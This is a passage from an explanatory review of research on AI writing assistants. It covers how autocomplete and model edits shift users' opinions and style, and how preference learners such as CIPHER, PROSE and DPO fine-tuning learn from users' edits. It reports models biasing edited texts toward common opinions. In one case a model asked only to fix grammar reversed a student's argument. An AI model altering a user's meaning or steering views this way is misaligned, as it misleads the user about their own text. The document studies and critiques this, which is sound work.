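The participants were also paid to write about topics chosen for them. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media because people's views on it are mixed and not too entrenched. The later experiment found shifts on the death penalty and fracking, so the effect isn't confined to mild topics. But someone writing to her own member of parliament might read the suggestions more critically. She might also know more about the subject, so the suggestions would add less.

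Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on both autocomplete studies and the interviews, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. The models used are also several generations old. A newer model would probably write better arguments, but it might be harder to make it argue for only one side.

The largest gap in the evidence is how long the shift lasts. Participants answered the surveys in the same session, soon after the writing task. The suggestions were no longer on the screen, so the shift did outlast them at least briefly, but people would still have remembered the arguments and their own essays. In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers waited weeks between the first survey and the writing task, but not between the writing task and the last survey.

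None of the published results includes a later follow-up, so they can't separate anchoring from a lasting preference shift. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the effect persists for weeks or months. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was likely to be transient, but they did not test this. They later invited their participants, including those from the pilot studies, to a short task explaining the experiment, which 1,469 people completed. Repeating the survey question at the start of that task would have given a first measure of persistence.

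A follow-up could be modeled on *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo study in which people talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot about free trade and legal markets for kidneys. The study measured their opinions immediately after the conversation and again after one, seven and 18 weeks. Most of the immediate changes remained after a week. Persuasive conversations differ from autocomplete, however, because the user knows the chatbot is arguing with her and can argue back.

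The test proposed for the formal email, in which users later write without help, would also work for autocomplete. The researchers would replace the two drafts with favourable and critical suggestions and repeat the survey at the end. They would have to wait until after that survey to explain the experiment, because an explanation could change the answers. If the groups still differed, the designers of a preference learner would have to decide whether it should serve the opinion a user had before she used the assistant or the one she has now.

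## Essays that drift toward the model's style and meaning

A writing tool's model has habits of style and opinion even without the hidden instructions used in the autocomplete experiments, and all of the tool's users are exposed to the same habits. A preference learner can handle drafts that push users in different directions much more easily than drafts that push them all the same way.

### Indian and American writers with the same suggestions

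For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had each lived in only one country. Each participant wrote three short texts in English, on their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with autocomplete. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without it.

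The suggestions came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose instructions did not mention culture. When the researchers added a request for American suggestions, the model behaved much as before. It already defaulted to Western suggestions and switched to Indian ones only when the writer's own words indicated an Indian context. Its first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas.

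Texts by Indians and Americans on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Texts also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans, a difference that was not significant. The researchers, unlike Jo and Raghavan, did not correct for overlap between pairs, so these results are less certain than their tests indicate.

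Indian and American texts could become more similar because either group's writing changed, or both did. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with suggestions in each country to unaided texts from the other. Suggestions moved Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations towards unaided American writing, and American texts 0.12 towards unaided Indian writing. Both groups may have moved towards the model's own style, which is closer to the American one.

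The change went beyond the choice of food or festival. A simple program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6 percent of the time on unaided texts and 83.5 percent on texts written with suggestions. On the emails alone, which give little reason to mention festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, and always guessing "India" would have scored about 55. The email figures are rough because they come from only 53 unaided emails and 65 assisted ones. Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

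The two groups also used the suggestions differently.

| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, without and with suggestions | 278 and 180 seconds | 232 and 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Suggestions accepted in an average text | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text from the model | 53% | 42% |
| Texts with at least one modified suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

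The difference in time saved between Americans and Indians was not significant. Agarwal and colleagues say that Americans benefited more in the sense that they gained more speed from each suggestion they accepted, while Indians had to accept more suggestions to save a similar amount of time.

The difference in modification, about four percentage points between the groups, could easily be chance. The researchers tested 100 random samples from the same texts as if they were 100 new observations, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Within each group, the results varied by four or five points from sample to sample. Indians also accepted more suggestions, which gave them more chances to modify one.

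Indian writing may have shifted further than American writing partly because Indian participants used more of the model's text. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this is part of the finding, not a flaw, since people in different countries do rely on AI to different degrees. That seems right as a description of what happens when a company releases one tool everywhere. But the experiment can't show how far each group's writing would have shifted if both had used the same amount of the model's text.

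Two essays on Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, show how a description can change without becoming wrong. One participant, writing alone, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps, fireworks, gifts, family gatherings and a time of "happiness and warmth", but not worship. These were different people, so one pair of essays proves little, but the researchers saw the same loss of detail when they compared other essays by hand. An edit log would record which phrases the second writer accepted, but not that this writer might otherwise have described worshipping a goddess.

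### Essays about money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether using an LLM changes what essays argue. They asked 100 Americans to write on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 55 of them to have a chat window with GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked, and the other 45 to write without AI.

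The researchers then divided the 55 by how they had used the model. The 28 light users said it had generated less than 40 percent of their text, and their chat transcripts were consistent with this. Some had asked only for arguments or feedback, and 12 people refused to let it generate any of the essay. The remaining 27 were heavy users. Only access to the model was randomly assigned, and participants chose how heavily to use it.

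Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, such as from 30 neutral essays in 100 to about 51. Light users' essays were similar in content to the control group's.

People with no strong view on money may be the most inclined to let the model write the essay, so some of the increase could have occurred without it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral about as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 people would be about 34 percent, much harder to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

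Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays fail to convey what users think. But the questions before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, not money, so there is no record of users' views on money before they wrote. In one published transcript, a heavy user asks for an opening paragraph arguing that people need money for basic needs but that it can't bring true happiness. Her essay was balanced because she asked for that, although she had first asked the model for a list of ideas.

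The result also seems to conflict with that of Röttger and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem more opinionated. The difference may come from what users gave the model. In the British study, the model started from a position the writer had already stated and made it sound stronger. Many heavy users in the American study gave it little more than a general question, which models usually answer by surveying both sides. If this explanation is right, the same model can make users sound more neutral or more opinionated, depending on the tool.

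### Students and models revising the same essays

Abdulhai and colleagues' second study avoids self-selection by comparing revisions of the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. The researchers gave the original essays and the same comments to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked for several kinds of revision.

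They plotted every essay before and after revision on a two-dimensional map of meaning, using the same kind of embeddings that measure similarity. When students revised their own essays, the essays moved short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in one direction, whichever company built the model, into a part of the map that held none of the students' essays. The models also removed much of the personal voice. In general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, while students typically changed the frequency of any class of word by less than 5 percent.

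The common shift was in favour of self-driving cars. One student had written that the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. When asked to correct the grammar, Anthropic's model wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A student who checked only for mistakes could easily miss that the model had reversed the comparison.

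Abdulhai and colleagues report that essays shifted even when they asked models only for grammar edits, but the size of the shift depended heavily on whether the prompt included the expert's comments. Measured with one embedding model, the average shift for grammar edits was between 0.010 and 0.013 without the comments. For the two models with figures for both conditions, it was about three times as large with the comments. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so models asked to correct grammar also received advice to do much more. The prompt for "minimal" edits was also misleadingly named, since it told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

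The students may have changed less partly to save effort, but that wouldn't explain why three models all moved the essays the same way.

Nobody in this study read the models' revisions and decided what to keep. The study therefore shows a common direction in the drafts (*d* in the earlier arithmetic), but not how much of it would reach the text a person sends (*e*).

The paper's third study compares about 9,000 pairs of peer reviews that people submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. Both reviews in a pair covered the same paper, but detection software had classified one as human and the other as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores, 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and listed lack of clarity as a weakness less than half as often. The conference banned AI-generated reviews, and senior colleagues could see each reviewer's name, so these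 reviewers had good reason to read the text before submitting it. Reviewers willing to break the rule may be less careful anyway, but the results suggest that AI can shift what people submit in a common direction outside paid experiments too.

### Posts that models were told to preserve

A model could change the style of a text without changing the opinion in it, particularly if told to keep the meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models from five families. They asked the models to improve real posts, or turn real arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics while preserving the original voice and meaning.

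Software scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the bias was the score after editing minus the score before. A model from Google's Gemma family significantly shifted the posts on every topic in the main set, towards "in favour" on all but atheism. Other models mostly shifted posts in similar directions. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, where most of the researchers work, the models tended to shift posts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

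Classifiers produced the scores, and no human readers checked whether the opinions seemed different. Polished posts tend to be upbeat, and a classifier might score an upbeat tone as support. The shift against the death penalty suggests that tone isn't the whole explanation. Adding a political viewpoint to the instructions also moved the scores in the expected direction, so the measure responds to real differences in opinion.

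A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict how it will edit. The correlation between the opinions the models stated and the biases they introduced was 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable view but still biased their edits against it.

A general instruction can also create a bias on a topic it doesn't mention. The social media platform X has a feature that uses the Grok model to explain posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations backed pro-life posts more often than pro-choice posts, by an estimated 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed a guideline about challenging mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer significant.

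#### What the simulations add

Tsirtsis and colleagues separately simulated what such edits might do to opinion across a social network. In their model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of the view they started with and the views in their contacts' posts. The weight on the starting view is λ, a measure of stubbornness. In the simplest version, AI edits every post, moving an opinion *x* to

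*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *ν* is the opinion that editing leaves unchanged and *m* is the weight the original opinion keeps. This has the same form as the equation for one edited email, with *ν* in place of the draft and *m* in place of *k*(1 − *s*).

If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run shift in average opinion is the average bias of a single round of editing multiplied by

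(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)].

With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. The shift grows because people read edited posts, adjust their views a little, then write new posts for the model to edit. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60 percent using AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round.

These figures follow from the assumptions that simulated users post whatever the model returns and that their readers take every post at face value. The researchers measured the editing bias they fed into the simulations, but they did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

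### Why a common pull misleads a learner

Suppose ten users would write an email at different levels of formality, on a scale from 0 to 10. AI drafts could move each text two points in a direction that varies by user, or they could move every text two points towards formality.

| User | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior preference | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |
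| Text after unrelated pulls | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Text after a common pull | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 |

Every text in the table is two points from what its writer would have produced alone, but only the common pull changes the average. This matters because the average of earlier users is a natural starting estimate for a new user's preferences. Real errors wouldn't cancel as neatly as they do in the table. If each is two points in a random direction, the average of ten will typically be off by about 0.6 points, and the average of a thousand by about 0.06. With a common pull, the average of a thousand users is still off by 2 points, and the extra data only increases the preference learner's confidence in the wrong estimate.

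The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem. If a developer trained the learner on some edited emails and tested it on others, its predictions would look accurate because the test emails contain the same two extra points. A measure of homogenisation, like the one used for the stories and pitches, could also fail to detect it, since the common pull leaves the ten users exactly as far apart as before.

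Comparing the edited texts with unaided ones would show the pull and make it fairly easy to correct. If a random sample of users wrote without drafts and averaged 3.5, the developer could subtract two points from everyone else's scores. But Indian texts seem to have moved further than American ones in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, so a correction estimated mostly from Americans would probably leave part of the pull in Indian users' data.

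### Whether users welcome the new style

The shift may not be an error. People often use a writing tool because they want to sound different. An Indian applicant writing to an American company, for example, might be glad to sound more American. If users like the result, a learner that moves them towards it is arguably working as it should.

Abdulhai and colleagues' survey offers some support for this. Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote alone, but they rated the essays as significantly less creative and much less in their own voice. They didn't find the writing significantly less of a struggle, so an easier task doesn't obviously explain their satisfaction.

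The satisfaction result is weak evidence that the two groups were equally happy. With 27 heavy users and 45 people in the control group, the study would probably have missed a difference smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The heavy users had also chosen to work that way, and anyone who would have hated a generated essay was free not to generate one. Their ratings are therefore a poor guide to how users would feel if a learner moved all of them towards the same style.

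Even if the ratings were equal, they could mean different things. A participant earning $8 for an essay on a set topic might be satisfied because it was good enough to submit, and might not care whether it sounded like her, though she might care in a letter to her sister. Or she might dislike losing her voice but think the essay was better organised, so the two cancelled out in a single rating.

The low ratings for voice suggest that these writers had not come to see the model's style as their own. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' experiment, however, felt that their edited texts represented them. They had edited every draft, whereas some of the heavy users had mostly assembled paragraphs that the model wrote. People may notice the model's voice when they have written very little themselves and stop noticing it once they have reworked the text.

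A writer can also want a text for its effect on readers while knowing that it doesn't sound like her. In further tests by Röttger and colleagues, readers trusted writers more when AI had helped the writers, so someone who wants to be trusted has a sensible reason to send the AI version. A preference learner that records only that she sent it, or that she was satisfied, will write her next email in the same voice, even if it's a personal one to her sister. With two more clicks, she could say whether a text sounds like her and whether she wants this one to.

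## CIPHER, a system that describes users' preferences from their edits

CIPHER, a preference learner built by Gao and colleagues, stores a user's preferences as a description in plain words. After a user edits an email, it might record "informal, short, no closing" and give the language model those words the next time the user asks for a similar email. The model stays the same, so nobody has to retrain it for each user or repeat its safety tests. The user can also read and correct the description, which would be much harder if the system stored preferences in the model's weights.

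### One round of CIPHER

The problem CIPHER tries to solve comes from a framework called PRELUDE, also by Gao and colleagues. In each round, the user supplies a *context*, such as an article to summarise or notes for an email. The system guesses her preference, writes a draft and receives her edited version. Its goal is to keep the total edit cost over all rounds as low as possible. CIPHER does this in six steps:

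1. It converts the new context into a list of numbers and finds the most similar past contexts by cosine similarity. Gao and colleagues tried retrieving one and retrieving five.
2. If it retrieved more than one, the language model combines their stored descriptions into a single description.
3. The model writes a draft from the context and this description.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
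5. If the edit cost is above a set tolerance, the model compares the two versions and writes a new description that would explain the edits. If the cost is at or below the tolerance, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used.
6. It stores the resulting description with the list of numbers for the context.

PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference lies behind every edit. This preference can depend on the context, so a user may want bullet points for an encyclopedia article and a chatty tone for an email to a friend. PRELUDE also assumes that the preference exists before the draft and doesn't depend on it, so *s* in the earlier arithmetic is always 0.

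Factual edits, like the dose corrections in clinical notes, don't fit this assumption. *Actionable Feedback* estimates that in a large sample of edited AI-drafted clinical notes, over 45 percent contain at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support, often because the clinician had information that the model lacked. CIPHER would still prompt the model for a preference that explains the change, so it might record a new test result as "likes specific detail". The method in *Actionable Feedback* sorts edits by type and undoes the unsupported ones before training. It also undoes edits that reflect one clinician's personal style, which would be the most useful ones for CIPHER.

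### When leaving a draft alone counts as approval

The tolerance in step 5 is for drafts that the user barely changed. A model prompted to explain such small edits would output that she has no preference, which would be wrong if she left the draft alone because CIPHER had described her preference correctly. CIPHER therefore treats the description as correct. An untouched draft has an edit cost of 0, so it counts as approval however low the tolerance is.

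This works if she reads the draft carefully and fixes whatever she dislikes. If she fixes only some of it, or anchors on the draft, CIPHER can store its own guess as her preference. This is a *false confirmation*, like counting a clinician's unedited reply as approval of its errors.

Small edits can also cause false confirmations. Deleting "Kind regards" changes only a few tokens, the short pieces of text used to measure edit cost. If the tolerance is higher than that, CIPHER could confirm a preference for formal closings just after the user deleted one.

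Suppose, with invented numbers, that CIPHER describes a user's preference as "formal and courteous" but the user's prior preference is for chatty emails. CIPHER writes ten drafts from this description. A thorough editor makes edits above the tolerance 95 percent of the time, and an anchored editor 40 percent of the time. On average, the thorough editor leaves 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 false confirmations and the anchored editor leaves 10 × 0.6 = 6. An editor who wasn't anchored but stopped early 60 percent of the time would also leave 6.

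Later rounds combine these entries. CIPHER's memory doesn't record whether a description came from an edit or from a draft the user left unchanged. The prompt for step 2 labels all the descriptions as preferences "successfully being used" and calls for the "most represented" ones, so six copies of a wrong description can easily outweigh four correct ones.

The table shows how much this could matter if every edit above the tolerance produces a correct description and the model follows the majority when it combines five descriptions. The last two rows also cover only the case where CIPHER retrieves the most recent entries and these are all wrong at the start.

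| | Thorough editor | Anchored editor |
|---|---|---|
| False confirmations after ten drafts from the wrong description | 0.5 | 6 |
| Chance that at least three of five retrieved descriptions are wrong | 0.1% | 68% |
| Average number of wrong drafts before CIPHER changes course, retrieving one description | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Average number of wrong drafts before CIPHER changes course, retrieving five | 3.2 | 10.6 |

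In this example, even the anchored editor eventually corrects the system, because she still heavily edits 40 percent of the wrong drafts. But the correction takes much longer when the system combines five descriptions. Gao and colleagues note that one wrongly retrieved example usually does no harm, because the model follows the most common preference. For the same reason, the model keeps following the wrong preference when most of the stored descriptions are wrong.

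A developer could reduce the problem by labelling each description with its source and giving less weight to those based on an unedited draft. CIPHER could also occasionally use a different description to write a draft. If the user leaves formal and chatty drafts alone equally often, her lack of edits is very weak evidence of which she prefers.

### The simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER in 2024 with GPT-4 as both the writing assistant and the user. They ran 200 rounds of summaries and 200 rounds of emails. The simulated user had a written preference for each kind of document, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief" for encyclopedia articles. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, the best version of CIPHER reduced the total amount of editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails.

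CIPHER can lower the edit cost without describing the preferences correctly. In the email task, the version with the lowest edit cost produced a description that was closer to the true preference than to the other three only 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The past emails it retrieved were of the right kind about 27 percent of the time, also close to chance. The four email preferences overlapped considerably, so a generic description could probably save edits on all of them.

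Some mistakes also lasted a long time. For research abstracts, the simulated user wanted something like a tweet, in simple English with emojis. Sampled descriptions from rounds 20, 111 and 193 all wrongly listed bullet points as well. CIPHER may have picked this up from the encyclopedia articles. False confirmations could have kept the error in its memory, but so could repeated mistakes in step 5. Other errors disappeared, including a question-and-answer style that CIPHER had wrongly attached to encyclopedia articles in round 19.

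GPT-4 simulated the user in two stages. It first judged whether the draft suited the preference, and edited only if it didn't. Without the first stage, it edited every draft, even good ones. But Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, point out that a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish a draft that meets 65 percent of a preference from one that meets all of it. So even a simulated user, which never gets tired, can confirm an incomplete description of its preference.

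*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* makes the simulation somewhat more realistic by adding "weak users", who edit for only some of their preferences each time. But the simulation picks those preferences at random, so each one eventually shows up in the edits. A real person might fix the greeting every time and never bother to reorganise the paragraphs, and her edits would then never reveal how she likes her emails organised.

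Gao and colleagues also had three people edit summaries. The editors left 60 percent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 percent of those written from the true preference. But the researchers had told the editors which preference to apply and asked them to make no edits if the text already matched it. The simulated user's preference was also fixed in advance, so neither test could show whether a draft changes what someone wants.

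### What happened when people did the editing

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with simulated and human users. They compared an assistant that learned nothing with two simple preference learners. One showed the model the user's last five drafts and edits, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. For the running list, they prompted the model to infer preferences from the changes users had "made (or not made)", explicitly treating unedited text as evidence.

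When GPT-4o played the user, both learners did better than the assistant that learned nothing after just one edit, but then stopped improving. When people were the users, showing the model their earlier edits did not significantly improve its drafts across ten summaries. Drafts written with the running list were closer to the final texts, but that group had only eight people, and all of them seemed to cut whole sentences and reword little. Gröner and Chiou suspect that the system's longer loading times tired people out or drove away the more careful ones. If so, people changed less of the drafts partly because they put in less effort.

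Before editing each draft, the participants also rated how well it suited its audience. These ratings correlated only weakly with the amount of editing (−0.32). In a simple linear model, the ratings would account for about a tenth of the variation in editing, so how much people edited a draft was a poor guide to what they thought of it.

Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, taking this as a sign that they weren't trying. CIPHER's rule counts the same behaviour as approval. Either interpretation could be right for a particular person, and the edit log isn't enough to tell which.

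Only 30 of the 64 people who finished the study remained after exclusions, and the researchers had told participants not to spend too long on each summary. The study shows that people edit less thoroughly than a simulated user. But the researchers assigned the goal, as Gao and colleagues did, asking participants to write for children watching television or for busy managers, so the study doesn't test how well a system learns someone's own taste.

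In both teams' simulations, the same model wrote and interpreted the edits. GPT-4o may be better at recognising its own idea of a children's style than a person's. Summaries that people edited for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for those GPT-4o edited, and used more varied vocabulary.

### Learning from text written without a draft

A preference learner can avoid the draft's influence by learning from text the user wrote without seeing a draft. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built one called PROSE, and they illustrate the draft's influence with a summary of an article about hot dogs. The system wrongly infers that the user likes a question-and-answer format, so its draft has four questions as headings. The simulated user, which actually prefers a style for young children, makes the language playful but keeps all four questions. When it writes a summary from scratch, it produces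 two ordinary paragraphs.

The preference for a children's style didn't cover headings, so the draft's questions didn't conflict with it and there was no reason to edit them out. A learner that imitated the edited text would write questions again. This is only one example, but it shows how a wrong guess can remain after a substantial edit as well as a light one.

PROSE first writes its own version of the task, using any information it already has about the user. It compares this with the user's text, revises its description of her preferences and writes another version, for up to five rounds. It then splits the description into separate preferences, such as "use emojis", and checks each one against her other texts. It drops any preference that those texts don't support well enough, which helps remove features that belong to one topic rather than to her style.

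To test PROSE, the researchers built a new benchmark, PLUME, in which the user and the assistant each do the task separately, partly, they say, to stop assistants from influencing users. GPT-4o played the user and had deliberately unusual preferences, such as replacing "and" with ampersands. The table shows how well each method's texts matched those preferences, averaged over four language models. The scale runs from 0, the score of a model that knows nothing about the user, to 100, the score of a model given the user's true preferences.

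| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| CIPHER | 40 |
| CIPHER's approach with improved prompts | 61 |
| PROSE | 73 |
| Showing the model the user's texts, with no description | 84 |
| PROSE plus the user's texts | 88 |

PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER, but 21 of those points came from better prompts. Just showing the model examples worked better on average than giving it PROSE's description, although a short description takes less compute to use and is easier for the user to correct. Both systems' descriptions were still far from complete: on a scale from 0 to 4 for similarity to the true preferences, PROSE's scored 1.49 and CIPHER's 1.44.

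The table also can't show that unaided writing is better evidence than edits. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues adapted CIPHER to learn from the user's own texts, so every method that learned used the same kind of evidence. A fair comparison would give one learner people's edits and another the texts they wrote alone, then test both on new unaided writing. The data from Baumler and colleagues would allow a small version of this.

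Sixteen people also compared the final texts. They chose those written using PROSE and the user's texts over those written using the user's texts alone in 69 percent of comparisons, and over CIPHER's in 92 percent. The user preferences again came from the benchmark, not from the judges.

#### The limits of old samples

A person's past writing shows how she wrote for a particular purpose at a particular time. A condolence letter, for example, is poor evidence of how she wants to write a product announcement, and she may have no earlier announcement to provide.

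Samples also go out of date. If she has changed jobs and now writes more formally by choice, a learner that relies on her old emails will keep making her drafts too informal. Newer samples of her unaided writing may include a lasting preference shift after months of using AI drafts. The system could date each sample and record how much she had used the assistant by then, but it would still have to choose which version of her style to follow.

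She may also want something better than she can write herself. Many participants in Röttger and colleagues' study chose the model's paragraph over their own. An assistant that imitated their unaided writing would not have given them that option.

Users may also not want to write new samples. After trying both methods, 58 of Baumler and colleagues' 81 participants said they would rather edit an AI draft than write alone when personal style mattered. But a system may not need many samples. The PLUME tests used only five texts per user, and *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) personalised suggestions for a randomly chosen half of its participants, using one brief writing sample from each. An assistant could ask for a paragraph when the user signs up, then perhaps another every few months for the kinds of text she writes most.

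### Tests on people's own preferences

Some newer systems have been tested by people with their own tastes, though not through their edits. *PREFINE* (2025) personalises stories by building a scoring guide for each reader and revising the story to meet it. Its stories got the highest average preference scores from actual users among the methods compared. Partial editing can't explain these scores because users rated finished stories, but the scores don't show how users would have written the stories themselves.

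The equal ratings in Baumler and colleagues' experiment suggest a different weakness in ratings of how well a text matches someone's own style. A user might give equally good ratings to an assistant trained on edits because it learned the preference she had before seeing the draft, or because she accepted the draft's style as her own.

None of these studies tests whether a learner like CIPHER can recover from a wrong guess when people edit towards their own preferences. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning users a starting description of either "formal" or "chatty" and letting CIPHER learn from their edits for several weeks. If the two groups' stored descriptions still differed at the end, the starting guess would have caused at least part of the difference. A few emails written without the assistant would then show whether the users' own writing had also diverged, or only CIPHER's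 descriptions of it.

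## Fine-tuning a model on users' edits

*Fine-tuning* changes the language model itself, whereas CIPHER changes only the written description of the user. A developer collects thousands of edited drafts and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that later drafts need less editing. Gao and colleagues listed this as future work, and two of them were on the team that pursued it in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*.

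Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues start from records that each contain a context *x* (such as the notes for an email), a draft *y* and the edited text *y*′. They treat a model as a *policy* π, where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y* in context *x*. The *reference policy*, π₀ here, is the model that wrote the drafts.

### Three ways to train on one edit

The simplest method is imitation, which trains the model to write the edited text. It chooses the policy with the highest average of

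log π(*y*′ | *x*).

If the user doesn't edit the draft, *y*′ is the same as the draft, so the model learns to write more like it. Like CIPHER, imitation therefore treats an unedited draft as approved.

The second method treats the edit as a choice between two texts. It uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed for people's choices between two model outputs. Earlier methods trained a separate model to predict those choices and then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score, while DPO does the whole job in one step. With edits, as with the translation pairs, the edited text counts as the better one and the draft as the worse. DPO chooses the policy with the highest average of

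log σ(β log [π(*y*′ | *x*) / π₀(*y*′ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]).

Each ratio compares a text's probability under the new model with its probability under the reference policy. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference between the two terms into a probability between 0 and 1. Training makes the edited text more probable relative to the draft, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference policy. When the user changes nothing, the two terms cancel and the record doesn't change the model.

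The third method predicts how heavily users would edit any given draft, then trains the model to write drafts with a low predicted cost. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the predicted edit cost, it looks for the policy with the lowest average of

*f*(*x*, *y*) + β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where the second term is a charge for departing from the reference policy. The difficulty is that a user only edits the draft she sees, so predictions about very different drafts are guesswork. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) has a similar gap, because it trains an assistant to predict replies to drafts that the assistant never showed anyone. It fills the gap by asking a simulated user how it would have replied. Misra and colleagues instead make the prediction pessimistic. Of all the cost functions that fit the data about equally well, they use the highest cost for each draft. They found this impractical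 to compute, so they analysed the third method but did not run it.

### The balance equation

To say what any of these methods will learn, the theory needs an assumption about how edits relate to what users want. Let *q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) be the probability that a user turns draft *y* into *y*′, and let π⋆ be the ideal policy. Misra and colleagues assume that

*q*(*y*′ | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y*′) = π⋆(*y*′ | *x*) / π⋆(*y* | *x*).

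They call this the *balance equation*. If the ideal policy signs off with "thanks" four times as often as with "kind regards", then users who see "kind regards" must be four times as likely to change it to "thanks" as users who see "thanks" are to make the opposite change. The equation fixes only the ratio of these two probabilities, so both could be large or tiny.

This is more permissive than CIPHER's assumption that the draft doesn't influence what the user wants. Here the final text can depend on the draft, but the draft's influence has to weaken edits equally in both directions, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

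In the paper's one example of a user who satisfies the equation, the user arrives at the best text with some fixed probability and at a random text otherwise, whatever the draft was. Such a user neither anchors on the draft nor partially edits it, and imitation would work perfectly on them.

### Two kinds of email

Suppose the only possible emails are a formal one and an informal one. Users want the informal one 80 percent of the time, for reasons that aren't in the context, so the ideal policy writes it with probability 0.8. The reference policy writes the formal one 90 percent of the time. When users get the wrong kind of draft, they replace it with the other kind 3/8 of the time and otherwise send it anyway. They therefore change a formal draft with probability 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.3 and an informal draft with probability 0.2 × 3/8 = 0.075. The ratio of these probabilities is 4 to 1, the same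 as 0.8 to 0.2, so the balance equation holds.

A model trained by imitation learns to match the mix of formal and informal emails that users send. About 36 percent of those emails are informal. Users changed formal drafts to produce 27 percent of all emails (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27), and another 9.25 percent were informal drafts that they left alone (0.1 × 0.925 = 0.0925). Only 10 percent of drafts were informal and the ideal is 80 percent, so imitation closes three-eighths of the gap, which is also the share of wrong drafts that users fixed.

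DPO uses only the drafts that users changed. Out of 10,000 drafts, users change 2,700 from formal to informal and 75 from informal to formal, a ratio of 36 to 1. This ratio exaggerates their preference for informality because nine times as many drafts were formal to begin with. DPO's reference policy corrects for that. With β = 1, DPO multiplies 36 to 1 by the 1 to 9 odds of informal to formal drafts and gets 4 to 1, which matches the true 80 percent preference for informality.

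The correction works only if the reference policy in the formula, π₀, is the model that wrote the drafts. If a developer switched to a newer model that writes the two kinds equally often and used that as π₀, the same edits would give odds of 36 to 1, or 97 percent informal. The result also depends on β. The theory uses DPO without β, which is the same as setting β = 1, but the experiments used 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.5, DPO trained to completion would make 99 percent of the emails in this example informal.

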